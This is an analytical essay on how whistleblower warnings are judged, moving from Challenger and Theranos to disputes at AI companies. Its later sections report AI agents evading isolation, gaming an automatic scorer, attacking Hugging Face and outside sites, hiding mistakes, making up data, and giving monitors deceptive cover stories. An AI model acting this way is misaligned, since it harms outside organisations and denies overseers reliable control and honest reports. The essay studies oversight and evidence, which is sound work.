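No two of these cases differ in only one respect, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of one factor as an experiment could. The comparison can still show whether a factor was necessary for a warning to succeed, or enough by itself.

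### A licence, a trend and the burden of proof

Galatis and the Thiokol engineers were technical experts who warned that their employers were reducing a safety margin. Galatis had a document that set out what the plant was allowed to do, so an investigator could confirm his main claim without predicting whether the pool would boil. The Thiokol engineers had to predict how a seal would behave at a temperature no shuttle had flown in.

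The Thiokol engineers had something like a formal operating limit to cite. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, argued that it had qualified the boosters only for 40 to 90°F. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald called that reading asinine, because so much fuel would barely cool even in extreme cold. But they had this exchange while Thiokol's managers were off the line, and the engineers had built their main case on the 53°F figure. A clear, agreed temperature limit might have supported their case better than a trend in the data.

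This comparison of written rules with trends is not entirely fair, because Galatis had years to make his case and the engineers had one evening. The nuclear regulator had also known about Millstone's practice for years without stopping it, so a claim that is easy to check can still fail to prompt action if the people able to check it have grown used to the problem. Vaughan's account of NASA seems to fit that regulator quite well.

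The engineers also faced a reversed burden of proof. In a launch review, a contractor normally had to show that its equipment was ready to fly. Lund testified that on that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which the engineers could not do. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, observed that they could hardly have proved that cold seals would fail, because seals had leaked on earlier flights without destroying the shuttle.

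To illustrate such a reversal with invented numbers, suppose that a manager, after hearing the engineers, thinks the joint has a 20% chance of failing. If the rule is to launch unless failure is at least 95% certain, the manager launches. If the rule is to wait unless the chance of failure is below 1%, the manager waits, despite believing the engineers no more than before.

To change the first decision, the engineers would have needed new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 76, stronger than the test log in the earlier example. To change the second, launch supporters would have needed evidence about 25 times as probable if the joint was safe as if it was not. With so little data on cold launches, neither side could have produced such evidence by the next morning, so whichever side carried the burden of proof was going to lose. The second rule fits the stakes much better. If losing a crew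 is 1,000 times as bad as a delay, a delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 0.1%.

Not everyone agrees that the burden shifted. Robison and colleagues quote another Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, who thought the call was very much like an ordinary readiness review. Hardy said that nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. He had a point about the timing, but past success offers the least reassurance under untested conditions, such as a new temperature.

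An AI engineer who asks for a delay can face the same problem. If the company releases models by default, the engineer has to prove that a model is dangerous, often with only a few test results. Those results might be enough to hold the model back if the company's default is to wait until testers have shown that it is safe.

### Rank and records

Position did not decide whose claims held up. Grusch had rank, security clearances and a record of service, and he quickly got a respectful public hearing. Cheung and Shultz were graduates at the bottom of Theranos, which had a celebrated founder and a board full of famous names, and the company brushed them aside. But inspectors could enter the laboratory and read its quality records, and they confirmed what the two had described. When AARO followed up the stories about alien craft, it traced them to a stealth fighter and some ordinary metal.

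The whistleblowers' position therefore seems to have affected who listened at first much more than it affected what investigators found. That is reassuring only when someone investigates. Without the inspectors and the newspaper, Theranos might have gone on reporting unreliable results to patients for years.

Sean Kirkpatrick, AARO's first director, has since warned against giving too much weight to rank, calling trust in a witness's credibility a "classic authority bias" (Wehner, 2026, *Former Pentagon UFO chief disputes FBI black triangle sighting*). He was discussing a sighting by FBI staff, but the point also applies to Grusch. AARO likewise distinguishes a witness's sincerity from the ability to interpret events accurately. Grusch may well have reported faithfully what people told him.

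### The same warning in a different channel

DeKort's case shows the effect of the channel more clearly, because the engineer and the main allegations stayed the same. Newspapers that had turned down the story covered it after the video appeared. The video made DeKort's account easy to find, and an engineer accusing a defence contractor on YouTube was novel enough to be a story in itself, but the video added no proof that the equipment was faulty. A public channel can therefore win attention for a true warning, but presumably also for a false one told equally well.

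The Theranos case is similar. George Shultz had every reason to trust his grandson's honesty, but he could not easily check a blood test and had put his own reputation behind the company. The federal inspectors who received Cheung's letter had no particular reason to trust her, but they could examine the laboratory and so did not need to take her word.

Official channels have a mixed record in these cases. The Thiokol engineers used theirs correctly but failed to stop the launch, partly because their warning had to pass through managers who could withdraw it. Hardy's promise not to launch over the contractor's objection gave a veto to Thiokol as a company, but not to its engineers. Grusch took his claims to an inspector general, which gave them standing in Congress but did not make them any better supported.

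### Documents and independent evidence

Graham's central claim is now more secure than Haugen's, because Merck's trial produced a similar result by a different method, and Merck had every reason to hope for the opposite. Haugen's evidence looks stronger at first because it included her employer's own words, while Graham had a statistical analysis that his managers disputed. But her documents all came from inside one company, and more of the same kind would not have established cause and effect.

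Documents were the better evidence for the other half of her case, which was about what Facebook knew. A leaked memo about a dangerous AI model will usually be good evidence of what the company knew, but listeners may mistake it for evidence of what the model can do.

### Why famous cases mislead

Everyone who reads about Challenger knows how it ended. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who had learned the outcome of an event thought it had been more predictable than people who had not, and were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. Tufte's chart also relies on hindsight, because it plots temperature, which the Commission had already identified as important. In 1985 the engineers were also considering changes in the putty, the pressure used in leak checks and stray hairs or lint in the joints, and the damage kept turning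 up in different places. Anyone making a chart that year would have had to choose among many variables.

Hindsight can also distort judgements of the whistleblower. Someone who correctly warns of a 20% risk will look wrong four times out of five. If Challenger had flown safely, some managers would have remembered Boisjoly as the engineer who nearly stopped a launch over a hunch, even though his reasoning would have been just as good.

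Famous cases are also a biased sample, because a warning is much more likely to become famous if it turns out to be true. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 warnings are true, and that half of the true ones become famous, usually after a disaster or a trial, but only 1% of the false ones do. There would then be 50 famous true warnings and 9 famous false ones. Someone who knew only the famous cases would think that about 85% of warnings were true, when the real figure was 10%.

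Outside checks supported at least part of the warning in six of these seven cases. At the median organisation with a reporting hotline, investigators confirm 44% of reports. Neither figure is a good estimate for AI warnings, but six out of seven is the worse one, because people chose these cases knowing how they had turned out. Grusch's claims became famous without being borne out, probably because so many people are fascinated by aliens. An engineer's mistaken report of a faulty valve doesn't attract that kind of interest.

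The selection also leaves out successes. On 27 January, the day before the disaster, NASA called off Challenger's launch because of crosswinds, and nobody will know whether that saved the crew from a different accident. Leaving out such cases makes organisations look less responsive to warnings than they are.

These biases matter less for learning how a warning can fail. The Commission's transcripts show managers softening a message as they passed it on, which would have been a fault even if the seals had held. But the biases matter a great deal for deciding how much to trust the next insider. A better sample for that purpose would include every engineer who opposed a shuttle launch, including those NASA overruled before flights that landed safely. If Hardy was right when he testified that the argument that evening was not unlike discussions before many earlier flights, there may have been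 many such objections.

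## AI warnings backed by documents or incidents

Outsiders have had evidence to check besides an insider's word in four disputes at OpenAI since 2024. The disputes concerned exit contracts, ignored e-mails, an attack by AI agents and three dismissals. The sample is small and comes from one company, but it shows how that company responded to different kinds of evidence.

### The exit contracts

Until May 2024, employees leaving OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned unless they gave up the right to criticise the company. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes exit agreements so broad that signers could not criticise OpenAI even by repeating publicly known facts. The restriction had no end date. According to Vox, which broke the story, signers could not even admit that the agreement existed. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether former employees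 said nothing because they had no complaints or because they had agreed not to speak.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, estimates that he risked about $2 million in equity, or 85% of his family's net worth. Because he hadn't signed, he was free to describe the terms in public, and he did so on LessWrong, an online forum.

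The company reversed its position within a week:

- On 17 May, Vox described the contracts.
- On 18 May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Altman said the clause should not have been in the papers and that he had not known about it.
- On 22 May, Vox published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity.
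- On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the agreement bound both sides.

The documents showed what the contracts said, but not whether Altman had known about the clause. His signature made his denial harder to accept, though chief executives sign many papers they have not read closely. The documents also provided little evidence about Kokotajlo's larger worry that OpenAI would not handle very powerful AI responsibly. Bullock and Arnold note that such agreements are common in the technology industry, so a company with safe models might well have used one too.

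OpenAI had reasons to give way quickly. Many former employees had copies of the agreement, so a denial would not have lasted long. AIWI cites a LessWrong post that put the number of people bound by it at more than 500. OpenAI also had little to lose if, as Altman said, it had never taken anyone's equity, because it was giving up only the threat to do so.

According to the same post, only five former employees' releases had been publicly confirmed. Others may have been released without announcing it, so this count is a poor measure of how many are still bound. More seriously, Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise did not change the law that had allowed it to propose the terms. Another AI company could offer its staff a similar contract, and fear of a lawsuit could keep them quiet even if the company would lose it.

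### The e-mails about monitoring

The two OpenAI employees who e-mailed executives about poor monitoring of model tests also left a written record. The executives cited the release schedule, and the employees said no extra security followed. The public learned of the e-mails only on 29 September 2026, when The New York Times reported on them, 11 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary of the article, reports that staff had spent months raising concerns about testing and had also asked whether the software OpenAI used for everyday security had flaws. The two employees said the company either dismissed these questions or acted too slowly. Employees also said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and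 that Altman was not deeply involved.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes any security report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts at once on flaws that outside researchers find. He added that OpenAI recognised the need to move faster and had slowed some of its AI development to strengthen security. In his reported reply, he did not dispute that the e-mails were genuine.

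Outside researchers told the newspaper about similar treatment. In July, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems with the help of an Anthropic model. OpenAI at first questioned the method, and Stuckey belittled the effort in a shared chat channel. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. In September, the non-profit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose a user's private ChatGPT conversations. Its analyst Patrick Wardle said the report stalled in the official programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI directly. They responded promptly, and OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500.

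These accounts corroborate the employees' complaint that OpenAI was slow to respond, because the researchers did not get their information from the employees. The accounts don't cover whether the company monitored its model tests properly. The researchers' claims were also easier to verify than the employees', because the researchers could demonstrate a flaw and OpenAI's engineers could confirm it by repeating the steps. A complaint that monitoring is inadequate is a judgement, which an executive with a deadline can dispute.

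AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) describes a November Reuters investigation in which five people said that staff had raised concerns about security practices even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The concerns covered access to code, research documents and internal tools. The story came after OpenAI disclosed that somebody had planted a recording device in a conference room that its executives used. Several former employees said they were not surprised. OpenAI disputed the criticism and said it protects its sensitive systems. People's claims after an event that they saw it coming are weak evidence, and none of these concerns was about watching AI agents during a test.

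### How the attack changed the value of the e-mails

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave messages for one another. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the permitted way, and they began looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

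The attack made the e-mails much more persuasive. Suppose an outsider had thought there was a 20% chance that OpenAI's monitoring was seriously inadequate. If employees were three times as likely to write such e-mails when monitoring was inadequate, reading them before July would have raised this to 43%. If an attack lasting several days was ten times as likely when monitoring was inadequate, the attack alone would raise the 20% to 71%, and the attack and the e-mails together would raise it to 88%. The e-mails triple the odds in either case, but they leave the reader fairly sure only after the attack.

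This calculation probably overstates the e-mails' value as evidence, because a disaster brings to light the warnings that fit it, and outsiders cannot see how many other warnings executives received that year.

OpenAI's own technical report on the incident gives the employees better support. It states that the guardrails OpenAI uses on released products would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR did not investigate the matter, but thought the filters OpenAI had turned off for the test would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. Turning off a filter that blocks hacking makes sense in a test of hacking, but it does not require turning off the systems that detect unsafe behavior. OpenAI now plans to monitor the models' written reasoning more closely.

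The employees' general worry looks correct, although the safeguards they wanted are not described in the published accounts. Before July, only executives had the warning, so no outsider could have rejected it. The executives could have settled the question by looking at how their own staff monitored the tests.

### Six days inside OpenAI

METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra to examine OpenAI's internal records with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and published their report on 26 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

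OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts showing what individual agents did and how they reasoned. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the internal model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too. They also had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching the company's systems.

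Returning gave the investigators a more complete record and let them correct a mistake. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Like the single striking log in the earlier example, this was a selected sample, though here the company had selected it. When the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI ran a simple search for every agent that had accessed the main message board and gave them 1,196 transcripts. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. On the third visit they also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was an agent's name.

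The three investigators were unusually frank about the limits of their report. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for much of the analysis. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model. It made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it missed a large amount of data for a draft chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they could not rule out that it had.

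OpenAI also had some control over what METR could publish. It could remove any non-public information, and it allowed no more than 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although the private version had over 100. METR states that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR also admits that the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

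Their agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the agents' misbehaviour in May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of the company's investigation. None of the questions covered whether anyone had warned OpenAI. The best outside evidence about the attack therefore doesn't show whether executives handled the employees' e-mails reasonably.

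The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants for a thorough inquiry: the ability to run every model involved, full transcripts, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators had most of the transcripts and some interviews, but no access to the main model or the training data. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates US plane crashes.

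The criticism is fair about the report's scope. But the report is hard to dismiss as a whitewash of the agents' behaviour, because OpenAI let its visitors publish details that embarrassed the company. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found the report far more revealing than OpenAI's own, which he thought showed little reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture. He added that readers would have dismissed the same events as too obvious in fiction.

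### More companies disclose incidents

By the end of September, according to 凤凰网, OpenAI's systems were known to have broken into, or tried to break into, other organisations in about a dozen cases, including the websites of US government agencies. The systems had also hidden mistakes, made up data and moved files to the open internet without permission. Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed similar incidents, in which their most advanced AI had left a test environment and attacked outside computers without the company's knowledge.

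These disclosures are fairly strong evidence that the incidents happened, since a company has little to gain by inventing an embarrassing failure. They are much weaker evidence of how often such failures happen. OpenAI had the most known cases, which could mean that its models behave worse, that it has looked harder, or that it has been more willing to publish. Kokotajlo, who now runs a research non-profit, told The New York Times that the problem was in a sense specific to OpenAI, because of its poor security and sloppy training, but that the other companies were not much better. All of them have probably had more incidents than are known. When OpenAI reviewed its records in September, after a model got past its newest safeguards and reached the internet, it found earlier unauthorised connections that nobody had noticed.

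OpenAI then paused the training of its most advanced models. On 28 September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. A few months earlier, concerns from staff had not slowed a test. The researchers may have had better evidence this time, but executives had also just spent the summer dealing with the consequences of an attack, which probably influenced their decision.

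### Three dismissals

The disclosures had made OpenAI's dealings with outside investigators important to its reputation. On 1 October, news broke that the company had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that all three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks.

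On 8 October the dismissed safety team members published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They urged the company to keep its models' behaviour open to monitoring and to continue working with outside evaluators, and said that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, they also denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information.

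Each gave a separate account of the reasons they had heard:

- Balesni said that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.
- Korbak said that the company objected to the way he had communicated with METR but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
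- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's e-mail. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never did.

OpenAI says it dismissed three safety researchers after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company calls the violations a breach of trust and says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each of the three had broken policy more than once, and shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the recommendations in their letter. Forlini reports that OpenAI did not disclose specific reasons for the dismissals.

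The two sides agree on several points. Both want outside evaluators to have access, at least in principle. Wang does not deny that she still had access to the inbox. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling of information "went beyond" the employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of OpenAI's complaint against them, much as Balesni and Korbak say. The two sides disagree about whether what the three did was misconduct and whether it was the real reason they were dismissed.

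Outsiders can't settle either point from public statements. OpenAI has the access logs, the policies and its investigation's findings, but it may have legal reasons not to publish them. The former employees can report what managers told them but can't prove it if nobody wrote it down. METR presumably has its correspondence with Korbak, but it declined to comment on the dismissals. Wang's account may be the easiest to check, because a request to the IT department should have left a dated record.

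Even proof of a breach would not establish OpenAI's motive. Suppose a close search of any OpenAI employee's files would find a breach of the information rules 40% of the time. A company that wanted to remove a critic would often find a valid excuse, so outsiders could infer very little from it. If the figure were 2%, finding repeated breaches by all three would support OpenAI's account much more strongly. The most useful evidence would therefore be how the company treated other employees who had done the same things but had not spoken up about safety.

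*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on new models in place until there was independent oversight. They could reasonably ask for both without knowing which side was right about the dismissals.

### How quickly each dispute was settled

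| Evidence | When it became public | What it settled | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit contracts | May 2024 | The terms, within days | Whether Altman had known of them |
| Employees' e-mails | September 2026, months after they were sent | That executives had received a warning | Whether heeding it would have prevented the attack |
| Records of the attack | July and August 2026 | What the agents did, within about six weeks | Whether OpenAI's safeguards and decisions were reasonable |
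| Statements about the dismissals | October 2026 | Very little | Whether there was misconduct, and the real motive |

The contracts settled their dispute fastest because the wrongdoing was in the text itself. Anyone who read the clause could see the threat in it without trusting Kokotajlo or understanding AI. The e-mails proved only that somebody had given a warning, and readers needed other evidence to tell whether it was right. The records of the attack contained far more information than the contracts or the e-mails, but three specialists needed six days and a lot of computing to make sense of it.

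AIWI describes another case in which a company document was itself the problem. In August 2025, journalists published the contents of an internal Meta document about 200 pages long. It allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, and Meta's lawyers and chief ethicist had approved it. Afterwards, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation. AIWI worked from public sources and did not ask the companies to confirm its accounts.

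How quickly a company responds to a warning depends on how disruptive the fix would be as well as how convincing the evidence is. OpenAI could withdraw a contract clause in a day and lose almost nothing, whereas better monitoring might have delayed a model. Even if the two employees had sent executives conclusive proof, they might have waited longer for an answer than Kokotajlo did.

Documents also carry a risk for the person who supplies them. AIWI cites a report from February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages and e-mail, and used it to work out which employees could have seen the leaked information in news stories. An e-mail exchange between two employees and a handful of executives would be easier to trace than a clause that hundreds of people had signed, because far fewer people would have had copies.

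## AI warnings that rest on expert judgement

Most AI insiders who warn the public have no documents, such as contracts or e-mails, to support their warnings. They have worked on the models and formed a view of where the work is heading, and listeners have to decide how much to trust that view. In 2022 an engineer's colleagues rejected his claim almost unanimously. Four years later a researcher made a far more alarming claim when he resigned, and his chief executive largely agreed.

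### One engineer and a chatbot

In June 2022 The Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed LaMDA, an unreleased Google chatbot, was sentient, meaning it had feelings and experiences. Lemoine had been testing whether LaMDA would produce hateful or discriminatory language. He decided he was talking to a person, and that Google should get LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it. He said he reached this conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist, and then tried to prove it by experiment.

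Lemoine's evidence was a transcript in which LaMDA described a fear of being switched off. Google did not deny that the model had produced those lines. But a model trained on huge amounts of human writing will produce convincing talk about fear whether or not it feels any, so the transcript was very weak evidence of sentience, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Lemoine had also assembled the transcript from several conversations and asked leading questions, one of which assumed that LaMDA wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient.

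When the Post's reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered no. Lemoine said she had treated it like a robot, so it had behaved like one. He may have been right, but if LaMDA's answers depended on what the questioner seemed to want, his transcript was no better evidence than hers.

Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, the system Lemoine believed was sentient, and that it knew of nobody else who had come to his conclusion. He sent a message headed "LaMDA is sentient" to a mailing list of 200 colleagues, and nobody replied. Google put him on leave for breaking confidentiality and dismissed him in July.

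Google had an obvious interest in denying Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient, but Margaret Mitchell had no such interest, because Google had fired her as co-lead of its AI ethics team the year before. She read a shortened version of Lemoine's document and saw a computer program, not a person. Her agreement with Google is better evidence than Google's own statement, and outsiders could also follow the reasoning without access to LaMDA.

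### Thirteen signatures in 2024

The Right to Warn letter of June 2024 came from 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories listed risks ranging from deeper inequality to a loss of control over AI that could end in human extinction, and noted that the companies had acknowledged these risks.

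The letter named no model, test or incident. Its main factual claim was that AI companies know a great deal about their models' abilities and the adequacy of their safeguards, and have little obligation to share it. The signers asked companies to accept four principles:

- They would not use contracts to stop people criticising them over risks.
- They would give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts.
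- They would allow open criticism that protected trade secrets.
- They would not punish people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

A listener could support all four of the letter's principles and still think the talk of extinction was fanciful, so the response to the letter is a poor measure of how many people believed the forecast. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, welcomed debate and already had an anonymous hotline. VentureBeat noted that a week earlier the company had announced a new safety committee that included many of its existing board members. No leading company appears to have adopted all four principles.

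Some individuals were more specific. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI far more capable than people, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In August, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI remained at OpenAI. The company could have checked that figure against its staff list, but outsiders could not. Kokotajlo had himself left in April, so he presumably relied on others for information about later departures. Nolan (2025) reported in January that Steven Adler, another safety researcher, had quit OpenAI and called the race to build human-level AI a "risky gamble".

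### More than a thousand signatures in 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but argued that companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discouraged each company from slowing down alone.

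*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the public list of signers, saved on the first day, when it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The named signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The list also included recruiters, account executives and a content producer, who may know little more about unreleased models than the public does.

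According to figures quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff signed the statement. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Readers can infer little from them about the people who didn't sign, since many may not have seen the statement by the time of the count.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The companies' support made the statement hard to dismiss as the work of a disgruntled minority, but it also made signing less risky. In 2024 nearly half the signers had hidden their names, whereas in 2026 an OpenAI engineer could sign next to the company's chief scientist and head of safety.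 A single signature in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence that the signer was deeply worried.

The wording also made the statement easy to sign. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called it "softpedaling" and objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's models breaking out of tests or later ones wiping out humanity. Thezvi agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous, but defended it because blunter language would have lost signatures. He is probably right about that. But people who put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and people who put it at 90% could both have signed, so the list shows that concern is widespread without showing how serious it is.

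The policy analyst Tim Fist pointed out that the statement also lacked evidence about risk that would persuade lawmakers. A reader of thezvi's blog who sometimes talks to policymakers thought the statement would be useful anyway. The reader wrote that officials know they can't judge the technical questions, and that a credible public signal gives them cover to act. If so, a statement like this can lead to action without giving anyone a new reason to believe the danger is real.

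### Coxon's seven posts

Jacob Coxon, one of the signers, got far more attention for his resignation on 8 September than for his signature. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. CNN called him "relatively junior". In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) put the views of Coxon's seven posts at 169 million within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation had received.

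The posts gave no test results or documents, but outsiders could partly check one claim, that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Coxon had worked among these developers and was in a good position to know. According to Fortune, two current Anthropic employees, including Hubinger, the alignment lead, publicly agreed with him. Two colleagues cannot represent a whole industry, though, and an anonymous survey of staff would be a much better test.

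The belief may still be wrong. Hubinger soon added that, according to Anthropic's own risk report, present models have little chance of gaining that kind of power, so the worry is mainly about later ones. Reports of his own estimate conflict. CNN reported that he put the risk at under 10% over the next decade, while paddo gave his figure as over 10% this decade. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, has put the chance of extinction at around 50%, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), which notes that nobody can test such predictions. A listener who defers to experts still has to choose between estimates that differ, if CNN's figure is right, by a factor of five or more.

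Lemoine's colleagues rejected his claim, while some of Coxon's colleagues supported him. Outsiders can reasonably consider this, because colleagues are well placed to notice if someone has misunderstood the work. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were worried about safety, and the company has presumably attracted employees who share that worry. Some of Coxon's colleagues probably believed in the danger before they saw any of Anthropic's models.

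Anthropic replied that it had always been open about AI's risks and had some of the industry's strongest safeguards. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". They differed over whether a responsible person should keep building the models.

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 12 September Amodei had published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He promised to give outside evaluators a place inside Anthropic with access to its systems. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but promised nothing similar. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models on 25 September.

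On 29 September President Trump, who had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month, signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Under the voluntary accord, the companies agreed to have internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

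### The man who oversaw the safety reports

David Robinson, who also signed the July statement, announced his departure from OpenAI in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its framework for managing severe risks, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches.

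He objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

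Robinson gave listeners more to check than Coxon had. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of his essay, includes two examples. Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or stopping a reactor from melting down. He also wrote that once, after the Hugging Face attack, a monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and somebody stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later.

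OpenAI could check the first claim against its employees' work histories and the second against its logs. Even if both are accurate, they don't settle whether the culture is broken. Robinson may not have met the right colleagues, and a delay of two and a half hours could be scandalous or tolerable, depending on what the alarm was for.

His position adds some weight to his criticism of the company's standard of care. Outsiders had relied on the reports he oversaw, so the criticism also raised doubts about his own work. He does not seem to have been planning his exit for long, since on 10 September he was still advertising for an editor to work on safety transparency.

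An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It had just done both. The News International adds that OpenAI had notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. OpenAI took these steps before Robinson's essay, so the essay didn't prompt them. They are consistent with both the company's reply and Robinson's objection, which was that OpenAI waits for something to go wrong before it responds.

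### Two dozen sources, two companies

The Axios report of 24 November had more sources than any other news story about these warnings, but it named none of them. Mills wrote that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models to the public, and even whether to train new ones. Insiders disagreed about whether researchers could solve the problem of controlling the models. According to the sources, some of the most advanced models gave their monitors a deceptive "cover story" in place of their real reasoning. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

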